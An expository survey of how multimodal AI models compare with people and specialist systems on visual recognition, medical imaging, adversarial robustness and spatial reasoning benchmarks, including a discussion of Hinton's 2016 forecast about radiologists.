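| Science questions with images | 86.8 | 88.6 |
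| Finding a described object in a picture | 93.1 | 96.2 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Understanding video | 75.6 (Muse Spark 1.3) | 82.6 |
| Understanding driving scenes | 80.8 | 88.1 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
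| Microscope images | 23.8 | 82.0 |

For another 17, the only comparison was with an earlier model, usually a specialist built for the task:

| Capability | Best general model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Outlining objects | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Detecting objects in 3D | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Finding when something happens in a video | 38.6 | 35.9 |
| Making images from text | 96.2 | 92.6 |
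| Editing images (score from 1 to 5) | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Judging image quality | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| Understanding scenes for robots | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| Locating organs in 3D scans | 73.9 | 59.4 |
| Reasoning about satellite images | 50.0 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43.9 |
| Marking the joints of a body | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| Outlining objects throughout a video | 84.5 | 91.0 |
| Locating findings in flat medical images | 61.5 | 81.8 |
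| Locating objects in satellite images | 26.4 | 75.5 |
| Restoring damaged images (decibels) | 17.7 | 30.7 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Reconstructing a 3D scene (error, lower is better) | 1.40 | 0.61 |

On the last capability, steering a simulated robot to a target, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 78% of the time, but there was nothing to compare this with. Overall, the best general model matched or beat the comparison on 15 capabilities and fell short on 18.

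The object-detection result is the most striking, because every visual task used to need its own model. The system has to draw a box around each object, and a box counts as correct if its overlap with the right box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A 20-by-20 box around a 10-by-10 object fails, because the overlap is 100 and the total area is 400. The score combines the share of boxes that are right with the share of objects found. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1 and Qwen 3.8-Max scored 87.0, both above the 78.4 of Rex-Omni, a model designed for detection. But Claude Fable 5 scored only 31.1, so not every leading model could do this yet.

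The general models did worst on tasks that require exact output. GPT-6 Astra's error in reconstructing a scene was 2.3 times the specialist's. In restoring damaged images, it scored 13 decibels lower, or about 20 times the squared error per pixel. When it worked with an image-generating model to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, four pins became five and the writing on a banner changed. The result looked plausible, which would make such errors harder to catch.

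Some of the wins are less impressive than they look, because the "earlier model" wasn't always a specialist. For satellite reasoning it was GPT-5.4, so Gemini's lead shows only that one general model did better than another. The study also lists visual recognition among the capabilities that reach their comparison level, but according to its table, this is true only against an earlier model's score of 61.1, not the human score of 98.9.

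### What the hard tests can show

The best model of September 2026 scored 77.0 for visual recognition, eleven years after machines passed the human figure on ImageNet. Rasheed and colleagues deliberately preferred benchmarks on which current models still had room to improve, so the score does not mean that the model misidentified almost a quarter of what it saw. A model could recognise most things and still score low on such tests.

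This choice makes the study good at finding weaknesses. If people score 98.9 on a set of pictures and the best model scores 77.0, the model is missing things that people see easily. The study is also useful for comparing models, since all six took the same tests. It can't show what share of ordinary recognition tasks the models get right, because the pictures weren't a random sample of ordinary use. It also can't show how fast recognition has improved, since it has no earlier scores on the same mixture of tests.

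The successes are also more convincing because the researchers looked for tests that models still found hard. GPT-6 Astra matched people at reading text even so. The gap of 0.1 points is too small to count as a win, but all six models scored at least 93.8, so leading models now generally read text well. In 1972 Lighthill thought that even reading handwriting was far out of reach.

The human scores also need caution. The 45.5 for medical images, for example, is weak evidence of how well doctors would do unless one knows who took the test. The best results can also be expensive, since increasing a model's reasoning effort sometimes multiplied the cost by up to 13 for a small gain.

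### BabyVision

One of the 55 benchmarks was designed to isolate what models can't see. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, collected 388 questions that need hardly any language or knowledge. Some ask the solver to find two identical drawings among many similar ones, and others to follow a line through a tangle, count stacked blocks or continue a pattern. In January 2026 they reported these scores:

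| Solver | Score on all 388 questions |
|---|---|
| 16 adults with university degrees | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% |

The models did worst on tasks that look trivial. The best model counted the blocks correctly in 20.5% of pictures, while the adults made no mistakes. In another item, tangled lines connected a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini followed the newspaper's line correctly but swapped the other two, apparently by changing lines at a crossing. Chen and colleagues think that models turn pictures into something like a verbal description, which loses the exact course of a line. Image-generating models that were asked to draw the answer also did poorly. The best of them got 18.3% on a related test, and none completed a maze.

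The comparison with children received the most attention, but it is the weakest part of the study. Chen and colleagues tested 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, on a 20-question version of the test. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds and about 20 points below the six-year-olds, a difference of four questions. A different choice of 20 questions could easily have moved Gemini's score up or down by two or three questions. The abstract also compares Gemini's 49.7% on the full test with the ability of six-year-olds, who never took the full test. The comparison with adults is much sounder, because they answered all 388 questions and scored 44 points higher than Gemini.

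Scores have risen quickly since then. In June 2026, the best score listed by LLM Stats was 68.5%, from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. That closed 42% of the gap between Gemini and the adults in five months, measured in points, or 28% on the S-shaped scale that Ho and colleagues use. Rasheed and colleagues included BabyVision in their September tests but combined its results with those of other benchmarks, so their study gives no separate BabyVision score for GPT-6 Astra. Chen and colleagues had suggested that making models larger might not be enough to fix these weaknesses, partly because a model with 4 billion weights had scored slightly higher than one with 8 billion. Kimi K2.6's score doesn't settle that question, but it shows that the January results were a poor guide to models' visual abilities by the summer.

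## Visual recognition on unfamiliar images and in hospitals

ImageNet's test photographs came from the same web searches as its training photographs, so a system can do well on them and still fail on pictures taken differently. This matters to hospitals, for example, because they will use a system on patients and scanners that were not in its training data.

### New photographs of familiar things

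Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether models would score as well on new images collected by the same procedure as ImageNet's validation set. They took photographs from Flickr, the original source, and from a similar period, and gave paid workers the original instructions for checking them. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points on the new set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2. The best model dropped from 83% to 72% on its first guess and from 96% to 90% when allowed five guesses. The 2013 contest winner had reached 89% with five guesses on the original test, so the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

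Perhaps researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test images. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues found that, in percentages:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on both. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test, so the new pictures were probably just a little harder. ImageNet had measured the pace of progress well but overstated how accurate the systems would be on other pictures.

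*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) changed the pictures much more. Chairs in ImageNet mostly stand upright in rooms where chairs belong. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, following random instructions about which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera, so a chair might be on its side in a bathroom. ObjectNet shares 113 of its 313 categories with ImageNet, and the leading models scored 40 to 45 points lower on these than they did on ImageNet.

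Some of that drop came from how the researchers ran the test. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objected that they had given the models whole scenes containing several objects, although the models were supposed to label only one. Showing the models only that object removed a large part of the drop, which *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) attributes to unusual backgrounds. But ObjectNet's objects were mostly in plain view near the centre of the picture, so a person could usually tell which one to label. The full scenes were therefore still a reasonable test of whether machines see as well as people.

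Newer models have halved the gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 scores and closed the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a Meta model that learned from 5.4 billion web images and their captions rather than from ImageNet's labels. It scored 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on ImageNetV2 and 88.2% on the ObjectNet categories that are also in ImageNet. A model on the 2019 trend line with the same ImageNet score would have scored about 75% on ImageNetV2. Google's CoCa had already reached 82.7% on the shared ObjectNet categories in 2022, so most of the ObjectNet gap closed in about three years.

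The most likely reason is that the newer models trained on far more varied pictures. Billions of web images include many fallen chairs, so ObjectNet is less unfamiliar to these models than it was to those of 2019. Some of its photographs may also have ended up in the training data. Barbu and colleagues put a thin red border around each one so that people could find copies, but this only helps if someone searches the training data for them.

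### Pictures altered to fool a machine

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system get it wrong. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, the set of tiny photographs on which Karpathy once tested himself. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people often don't notice.

Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, and the attacker can shift each one in the direction that lowers the correct label's score. Suppose a network multiplies each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. Changing each value by 8/255 can then lower the score by 3,072 × 8/255 × 0.05, or about 4.8. In the earlier example, a lead of 1 was enough to make "teapot" the most likely label.

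Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a system still labels correctly after an attack alters them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with a standard set of four attacks. A network with ordinary training correctly labels 94.78% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which researchers attack the training images too. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as:

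$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, δ the alteration, *L* the error and θ the network's weights. The attack searches for the alteration that maximizes the error, and training adjusts the weights to minimize this worst-case error on average.

These are the best results on RobustBench by year of publication:

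| Year | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked their method first in June 2026. A rival built on their network scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, but only 73.10% on a stronger one. Steinhardt's forecasters had expected 70.4% by June 2022, but no system reached it until 2023, about a year late. Progress was also slower than in ordinary recognition. The best system's error on attacked images took more than five years to halve, whereas the winning error on ImageNet had halved every 21 months.

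### Why robust accuracy rose slowly

Adversarial training needs a lot of data and computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million artificial pictures, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's own training set. Attacking each picture in ten small steps, as is common, makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. The team estimated that matching people by scale alone would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Buying more chips therefore wouldn't be enough, though better training methods could reduce the computation needed.

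The test also has a ceiling below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered pictures and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original labels. Their projections for machines also levelled off near 90%. The record is about 16 points below a 90% ceiling, compared with 26 points below 100%. However, the human study was small and used pictures made to fool a robust network. Such pictures mislead people more easily than other altered pictures do.

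Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones on such images, using four combinations of dataset and attack. On average, the robust models were 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, and 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or similar design. The model that holds the CIFAR-10 robustness record classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. A company that sorts holiday photographs has little reason to accept this loss of accuracy to guard against attacks that may never happen.

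Researchers may also have lost interest. All 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2018 to 2024, which could mean that few people still work on the problem, or only that the leaderboard hasn't been updated. But a loss of interest can't explain the earlier slow progress. In 2021 the record rose by less than one point, although more than a dozen of the leaderboard's entries date from that year. The cost of training and the flawed test better explain those years.

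### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton allowed ten years at most. Both deadlines have passed.

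Hinton's forecast has a known date and deadline, but it doesn't specify what AI had to do better. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room when Hinton made the prediction, separates it from Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. A forum post, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, interprets the prediction to mean that AI should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, apart from legal requirements.

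In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in his 2016 prediction about radiologists and had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This narrower meaning fits the reason he gave in 2016, that deep learning could get much more experience than a person. It fits less well with his comparison of radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down, since he evidently expected the job to disappear as well.

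### How accurately AI reads scans

The best evidence comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

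| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial was designed to test the last row, because cancers that appear between screenings include those that radiologists missed. The margin of error runs from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more, so the trial shows that the AI version was not much worse on this measure, but can't show that it was better, although AusDoc's headline presents the difference as a 12% cut. The evidence that the AI version found a larger share of cancers is stronger.

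Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. If that means 44% fewer readings, each scan was read about 1.1 times on average instead of twice, so the AI replaced the second radiologist for nearly nine women in ten. Hinton's forecast was close to right for that role. But a person still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show how well the AI would have done alone.

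Other systems also work on scans from places that did not supply their training data. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* (Hall, 2026) reports that a model for detecting prostate cancer scored an AUC of 89% on such scans in an international study. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with cancer than to a random patient without it. Guessing would score 50%.

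General models were further behind radiologists on difficult diagnoses. On the 50 hard cases of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), qualified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51% for Google's model. Those scores are a year old and the cases were unusually hard, so they are weak evidence of how models perform on routine scans today. But even in September 2026, the best general model was far behind people on microscope images. By Hinton's ten-year deadline, AI could match radiologists at some well-defined tasks, but the evidence doesn't show that it could match them on everything they read.

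### How hospitals use it

Hospitals mostly use these systems to assist radiologists. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes an algorithm that meaningfully improved radiologists' detection of brain aneurysms, which are weak bulges in blood vessels. A more ambitious program, Aidoc's First Read, writes a draft of a whole report from a scan. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) covers the company's own evidence from more than 20,000 cases, and still classed the program as investigational on 30 November 2026.

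Some reasons for keeping a radiologist have nothing to do with average accuracy. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if an AI missed a tumour. And a system that is usually right can still be hard to use safely if it doesn't indicate when it might be wrong, and it saves less time if a doctor has to check every answer. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that on the second version of Radiology's Last Exam, many models gave wrong findings with full confidence.

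### What happened to the jobs

An economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology posts, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. The clinic may have hired people from other hospitals, so the national figure is the better guide. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by another 26% over 30 years, or a little under 1% a year.

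Part of the explanation is that reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Time saved on reading scans can go to this other work.

American radiologists' caseloads also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If AI had cut the time per scan by 20%, total reading time would not have changed, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Ageing patients and wider insurance increased demand, and AI tools added to it by making scans faster and cheaper. So a system can do a task well and save time on every case without reducing the number of people hospitals need.

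Hinton's advice was therefore wrong even on his narrower reading of the forecast, although hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without AI. To conclude that better image analysis would mean fewer radiologists, he also had to assume that reading scans was most of the job, that demand would stay about the same and that hospitals would let machines work alone.

Hinton's advice could have done real damage, because American radiologists typically spend five or six years in specialist training. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, fewer new radiologists would have qualified from around 2021, and today's shortage would be worse. A trainee who was in college when Hinton gave the advice replied to him in The New Republic in 2024, during the second year of residency.

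## Spatial reasoning in tests: relations, viewpoints and movement

Hardly any forecasts about spatial reasoning set a deadline, unlike Hinton's forecast about radiologists. Judging whether progress has been slower than expected therefore means relying on loosely stated expectations and on tests that are mostly no more than two years old. On these tests, the best models match people at some tasks and do badly at others that people find easy.

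### The parts of the ability

Spatial tests mostly measure five things:

- **Relations between objects.** A town lies inside one county. Can it touch the next one?
- **Mental rotation.** Six lettered squares form a flat cross. Which cube does it fold into?
- **Taking another viewpoint.** Two snapshots show a room, one facing the window and one facing the door. For someone standing by the sofa and looking at the shelf, is the window on the left?
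- **Estimating distance.** How many metres separate the keyboard from the television?
- **Following movement.** A robot vacuum crosses a floor diagonally and bounces off the walls. Which toy will it reach next?

Psychologists studied some of these spatial tasks long before AI researchers did. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that people took longer to match two drawings of an object when the angle between them was larger, as if they were turning the object in their heads. A machine doesn't have to match drawings this way, and the older programs didn't.

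### A relation problem worked by hand

The older approach used logic. *Relational reasoning in the region connection calculus* credits one of its best-known systems to Randell, Cohn and Cui. The version called RCC-8 allows eight relations between two regions, A and B, and exactly one of them holds for any pair:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| DC | A and B don't touch |
| EC | A and B touch only at their edges |
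| PO | A and B partly overlap |
| EQ | A and B are the same region |
| TPP | A is inside B and touches B's edge |
| NTPP | A is inside B and doesn't touch B's edge |
| TPPi | B is inside A and touches A's edge |
| NTPPi | B is inside A and doesn't touch A's edge |

Suppose the town of Ashby is inside Northshire and reaches its border (TPP). Northshire and Southshire share a border (EC). The harbour district is inside Ashby and reaches its edge, so Ashby's relation to the harbour is TPPi. The harbour touches Southshire at the border (EC). How is Ashby related to Southshire?

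Composition means working out which relations are possible between A and C, given how A relates to B and B to C. Here there are two routes from Ashby to Southshire. Going through Northshire, Ashby can't overlap Southshire, but the stretch of border it reaches may or may not be the one with Southshire:

$$\text{TPP} \circ \text{EC} = \{\text{DC}, \text{EC}\}$$

Going through the harbour, Ashby must at least touch Southshire, because part of it does. This route alone would also allow Ashby to overlap or contain Southshire:

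$$\text{TPPi} \circ \text{EC} = \{\text{EC}, \text{PO}, \text{TPPi}, \text{NTPPi}\}$$

Only EC is in both sets, so Ashby touches Southshire without overlapping it. A program can do this by looking up each pair in a table, and its answer is certain if the facts are right. The table doesn't always narrow the possibilities, though. If A doesn't touch B and B doesn't touch C, all eight relations between A and C remain possible.

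Early language models were unreliable at filling in this table. *An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8* (2023) found the model much better than chance but far from correct. *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* (2024) prints a table by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has mistakes in both entries needed here. The model wrongly added TPP for the Northshire route, and for the harbour route it wrongly added DC and left out NTPPi. Its two sets both include DC and EC, so someone using its table couldn't have told whether Ashby touches Southshire.

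Unlike RCC-8, a multimodal model can start from a picture of the map. It generates an answer using patterns it learned in training, usually without a table of relations. This lets it handle a photograph or a badly drawn sketch, but it may misread a border, and nothing guarantees that its steps are valid. A current model could also write a short program that applies the RCC-8 table, but the program would still depend on the model reading the map correctly.

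### What researchers expected

Terry Winograd finished SHRDLU, the best-known early program of this kind, at MIT around 1970. A user typed commands about coloured blocks on a table, and SHRDLU moved the blocks with a simulated arm and answered questions about where they were. It had an exact record of every block's position, so it didn't need visual recognition. Minsky and Papert hoped that work on such simplified worlds would lead to methods for the real one, but they gave no deadline, and Winograd later abandoned the approach.

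The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to expect slow progress. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he argued that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He reasoned that perception and movement had evolved over perhaps a billion years, whereas abstract reasoning was recent and people weren't especially good at it. On this view, people underestimate how hard seeing is because they see effortlessly.

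Moravec's argument predicts the order in which machines will gain abilities, but not when they will gain them. Alternatively, machines may lag in spatial tasks because the web contains far more text than records of people handling objects, rather than because the tasks are inherently harder. If so, the right training data should help quickly.

In December 2016, researchers at Stanford and Facebook released CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with questions such as "What colour is the cube behind the small sphere?" People scored 92.6% and the best system tested scored 68.5%. The researchers meant CLEVR to reveal weaknesses and didn't predict when machines would catch up. By June 2017, a DeepMind system had reached 95.5%. But it had trained on about 700,000 questions of the same type and couldn't have answered similar questions about a photograph of a kitchen.

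*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a harder test called VSI-Bench, doesn't give a date either. It describes the models' spatial intelligence as emerging but below human level, and attributes their limited scores mainly to weak spatial reasoning. The nearest thing to a dated forecast is the 2016 survey's video milestone, which machines apparently met early, but it requires producing a convincing view of a scene from a new angle, not answering questions about a scene.

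### Scores since 2024

VSI-Bench has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces. Some ask about the layout of a room or the order in which objects appeared, and others ask for a measurement. To score a measurement, the researchers check whether it is within 50% of the truth, within 45%, and so on down to 5%. The score is the share of these ten checks that the answer passes. If the true distance is 5 metres, an answer of 4.1 metres is off by 18%, passes seven checks and gets 70%.

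People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points above the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. People scored 94% to 100% on questions about layout and order. The gap was much narrower for measurements, which people also found hard.

By September 2026 the gap had shrunk to six points. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0% for a system built on a model with only 4 billion weights, and *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 72.3% for a larger one. Both systems are specialised, and the first was trained on several large collections of spatial questions. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports 61.4% for a method that needed no extra training.

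Some of the improvement may also come from shortcuts. If most rooms in a test have similar sizes, a model can guess a room's size without watching the video. The 4-billion-weight version of the system in *World As a Program* (2026) scored 69.7% on VSI-Bench, but the 9-billion-weight version scored 63.1% on a debiased edition of the test. The debiased questions may be harder, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much shortcuts raised the first score.

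MindCube (June 2025) tests whether a model can combine several views into one layout. For example, a plant might stand in the middle of a room. One photograph, taken facing north, shows a sofa behind the plant, and another, taken facing east, shows a shelf behind it. North is to the left of the second camera, so the sofa must be on the left, although it isn't in the picture.

*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that people got 94.55% right, while the best model got 47.62% and guessing would have got 32.35%. GPT-5 scored 93.33% when the camera had only turned on the spot, but 34.17% on scenes like the one with the plant.

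*SpatialOPSD* (2026) reports 56.3% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on a smaller version of the test. Some of the apparent gain since June 2025 comes from the change of version, because scenes like the plant one make up 86% of the full test but only 57% of the smaller one. Newer general models have probably improved further. In *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report average scores across four tests, including the smaller MindCube, of 74.0% for their specialised model and 73.6% for GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting.

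Researchers keep publishing harder tests, on which the gaps are wide again:

| Benchmark | What the solver does | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialGen-Bench, July 2026 | 14 tasks, from counting to planning a path | 87.8% | 61.0% (GPT-5.4) |
| GST-Bench, August 2026 | Work out a whole space from a video | 79.1% | 42.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| SpaceCast-Bench, October 2026 | Predict a room's layout after a change | 87.2% | 58.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

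These scores are from *Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), *GST-Bench* (2026) and *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026). None of the three studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so the scores show what was hard for slightly older models, not what the best models could do in late 2026.

Interactive tests show the same problem more clearly. *SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 760 tasks in simulated homes, streets and games, and the best model, GPT-5, completed only 17.4%. In *SpaceAct* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% and GPT-6 Astra 84.1%, but the tasks were different, so comparing the two tests doesn't measure progress. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) is more useful for that because it ran successive models through the same navigation tasks in a virtual world. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting completed 50.6%, Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, and GPT-6 Astra completed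 85.6%.

### The TuringSpace puzzles

The most informative recent comparison is *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026). It uses 125 puzzles in the style of CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The solver has to click, drag or step through frames on a web page, then press a button to submit. Each puzzle is a program that can generate new versions, so memorised answers are useless. The researchers tested each model on three versions of every puzzle, for a total of 375 attempts per model.

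Three of the paper's authors, who hadn't helped to build or review the 125 puzzles, each played one version of every puzzle. They solved 94.1% and took 33 seconds on average. The models ran at a medium reasoning setting where they had one. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%. The best model with public weights, Kimi K3, solved 32.0%.

| Type of puzzle | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
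|---|---|---|---|
| Reading relations in a fixed scene | 97.3% | 72.0% | 62.7% |
| Rotating, folding or cutting in the mind | 92.0% | 85.3% | 74.7% |
| Moving objects and correcting mistakes | 93.3% | 85.3% | 64.0% |
| Planning several steps ahead | 93.3% | 76.0% | 70.7% |
| Following scenes that change over time | 94.7% | 52.0% | 54.7% |

The gap between people and machines is therefore small for folding a cube and very large for following moving objects. The builders kept only puzzles that people could solve easily, so the results can't show how often models do better than people at spatial tasks. But with half a minute of ordinary effort, people still do better on these puzzles than models that can solve Olympiad mathematics problems. This is roughly the order in which Moravec predicted machines would gain these abilities.

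Ding and colleagues also counted how many puzzles were solved in all three versions. People solved 84.8% and GPT-6 Astra solved 58.4%. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a lack of reliable spatial understanding in the model. However, the human figure combines three different players, while the model's comes from one system. Astra's average success rate was 74.1%, so if its failures had been random, it would have solved all three versions only 41% of the time (0.741³). Its failures were concentrated on particular puzzles, so it was more consistent than its average suggests.

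A medium reasoning setting also understates what some models can do. On one version of the test, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 67.2% at its lowest reasoning setting to 83.2% at its highest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 29.6% to 74.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score hardly changed. The researchers chose medium because a person solves such a puzzle in about half a minute. That choice suits a test of website security better than a test of spatial reasoning.

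Moving scenes were the hardest type for the strongest models. In these puzzles, the solver steps through up to 16 frames to track people or objects. On all three versions, GPT-6 Astra solved only 24% and people solved 84%. Part of the reason may be that Astra ran with its standard prompt for operating a computer, which told it to combine several actions into one turn when possible. In a puzzle about which two people made eye contact, a model sent nine frame steps at once and missed the moment. Astra skipped something it needed to see in 15 of its 97 failed attempts, so better instructions might help, but most of its failures had other causes.

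### Misreading and misreasoning

To find those causes, Ding and colleagues sorted 380 failures by the three strongest models according to the first mistake that decided the result:

- The model misread the picture in 57.1% of cases. Most often it misjudged depth. In one puzzle, a model ranked glasses by how much water they held and put the nearest first because it looked largest.
- It read the picture correctly but reasoned badly in 35.5%, for example by folding a cube the wrong way.
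- It missed something because of how it acted in 7.4%. None of the failures came from clicking in the wrong place.

Seeing the result of a move often didn't help the models. One model rotated a crooked photograph, checked the result and submitted it as level when it was still three degrees off.

The rule for sorting failures increases the share counted as misreading. A model has to read a picture before it can reason about it, so one that did both badly would usually be counted as having misread it. By contrast, Yang and colleagues attributed about 71% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on VSI-Bench in 2024 to spatial reasoning. But they counted a mistaken distance or size as a reasoning error, whereas Ding and colleagues counted misjudged depth as misreading. The two figures therefore don't show that models have become better at reasoning and worse at reading pictures.

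Experiments that supply the missing information are better evidence. Li and colleagues gave models a written description of where things were in three dimensions, along with the usual SpaceCast-Bench pictures. Scores rose by an average of 30.7 points for the commercial models and 10.9 points for general models with public weights. So the commercial models could often predict what would happen after a change once they knew where everything was.

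Smaller models seem to have more trouble with the reasoning itself. Fu and colleagues decoded scenes from the internal numbers of several models based on Qwen3.5 with 4 billion weights. When the researchers rotated the decoded scene to a new viewpoint themselves, it gave the correct relation between two objects in 95.14% of cases. When they searched the internal numbers for the relation as seen from the new viewpoint, they found it in only 33.44% of cases at the first mention of the objects. The models had usually encoded where the objects were but had not rotated the scene. The strongest models may well have overcome this problem, since GPT-6 Astra did well on TuringSpace's rotation puzzles.

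Long reasoning can also make a misreading worse. In 293 failures by three models with public weights, the deciding mistake appeared within the first two steps 68% of the time. The models questioned it in nearly 90% of cases but abandoned it in only 7.5%. In 74% of the failures, they described something that supported their first reading but wasn't on the screen. Kimi K3, for example, worked out the correct landing place for a falling crate, then rejected it.

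### What training adds

Ding and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 solved puzzles. Its score on TuringSpace rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above that of Kimi K3, which has about 300 times as many weights. That gain isn't surprising, because the training puzzles were of the same 125 types as those in the test. The model's score on VSI-Bench also rose, from 50.5% to 60.4%, which is more interesting because the training puzzles were on web pages and VSI-Bench uses videos of real rooms.

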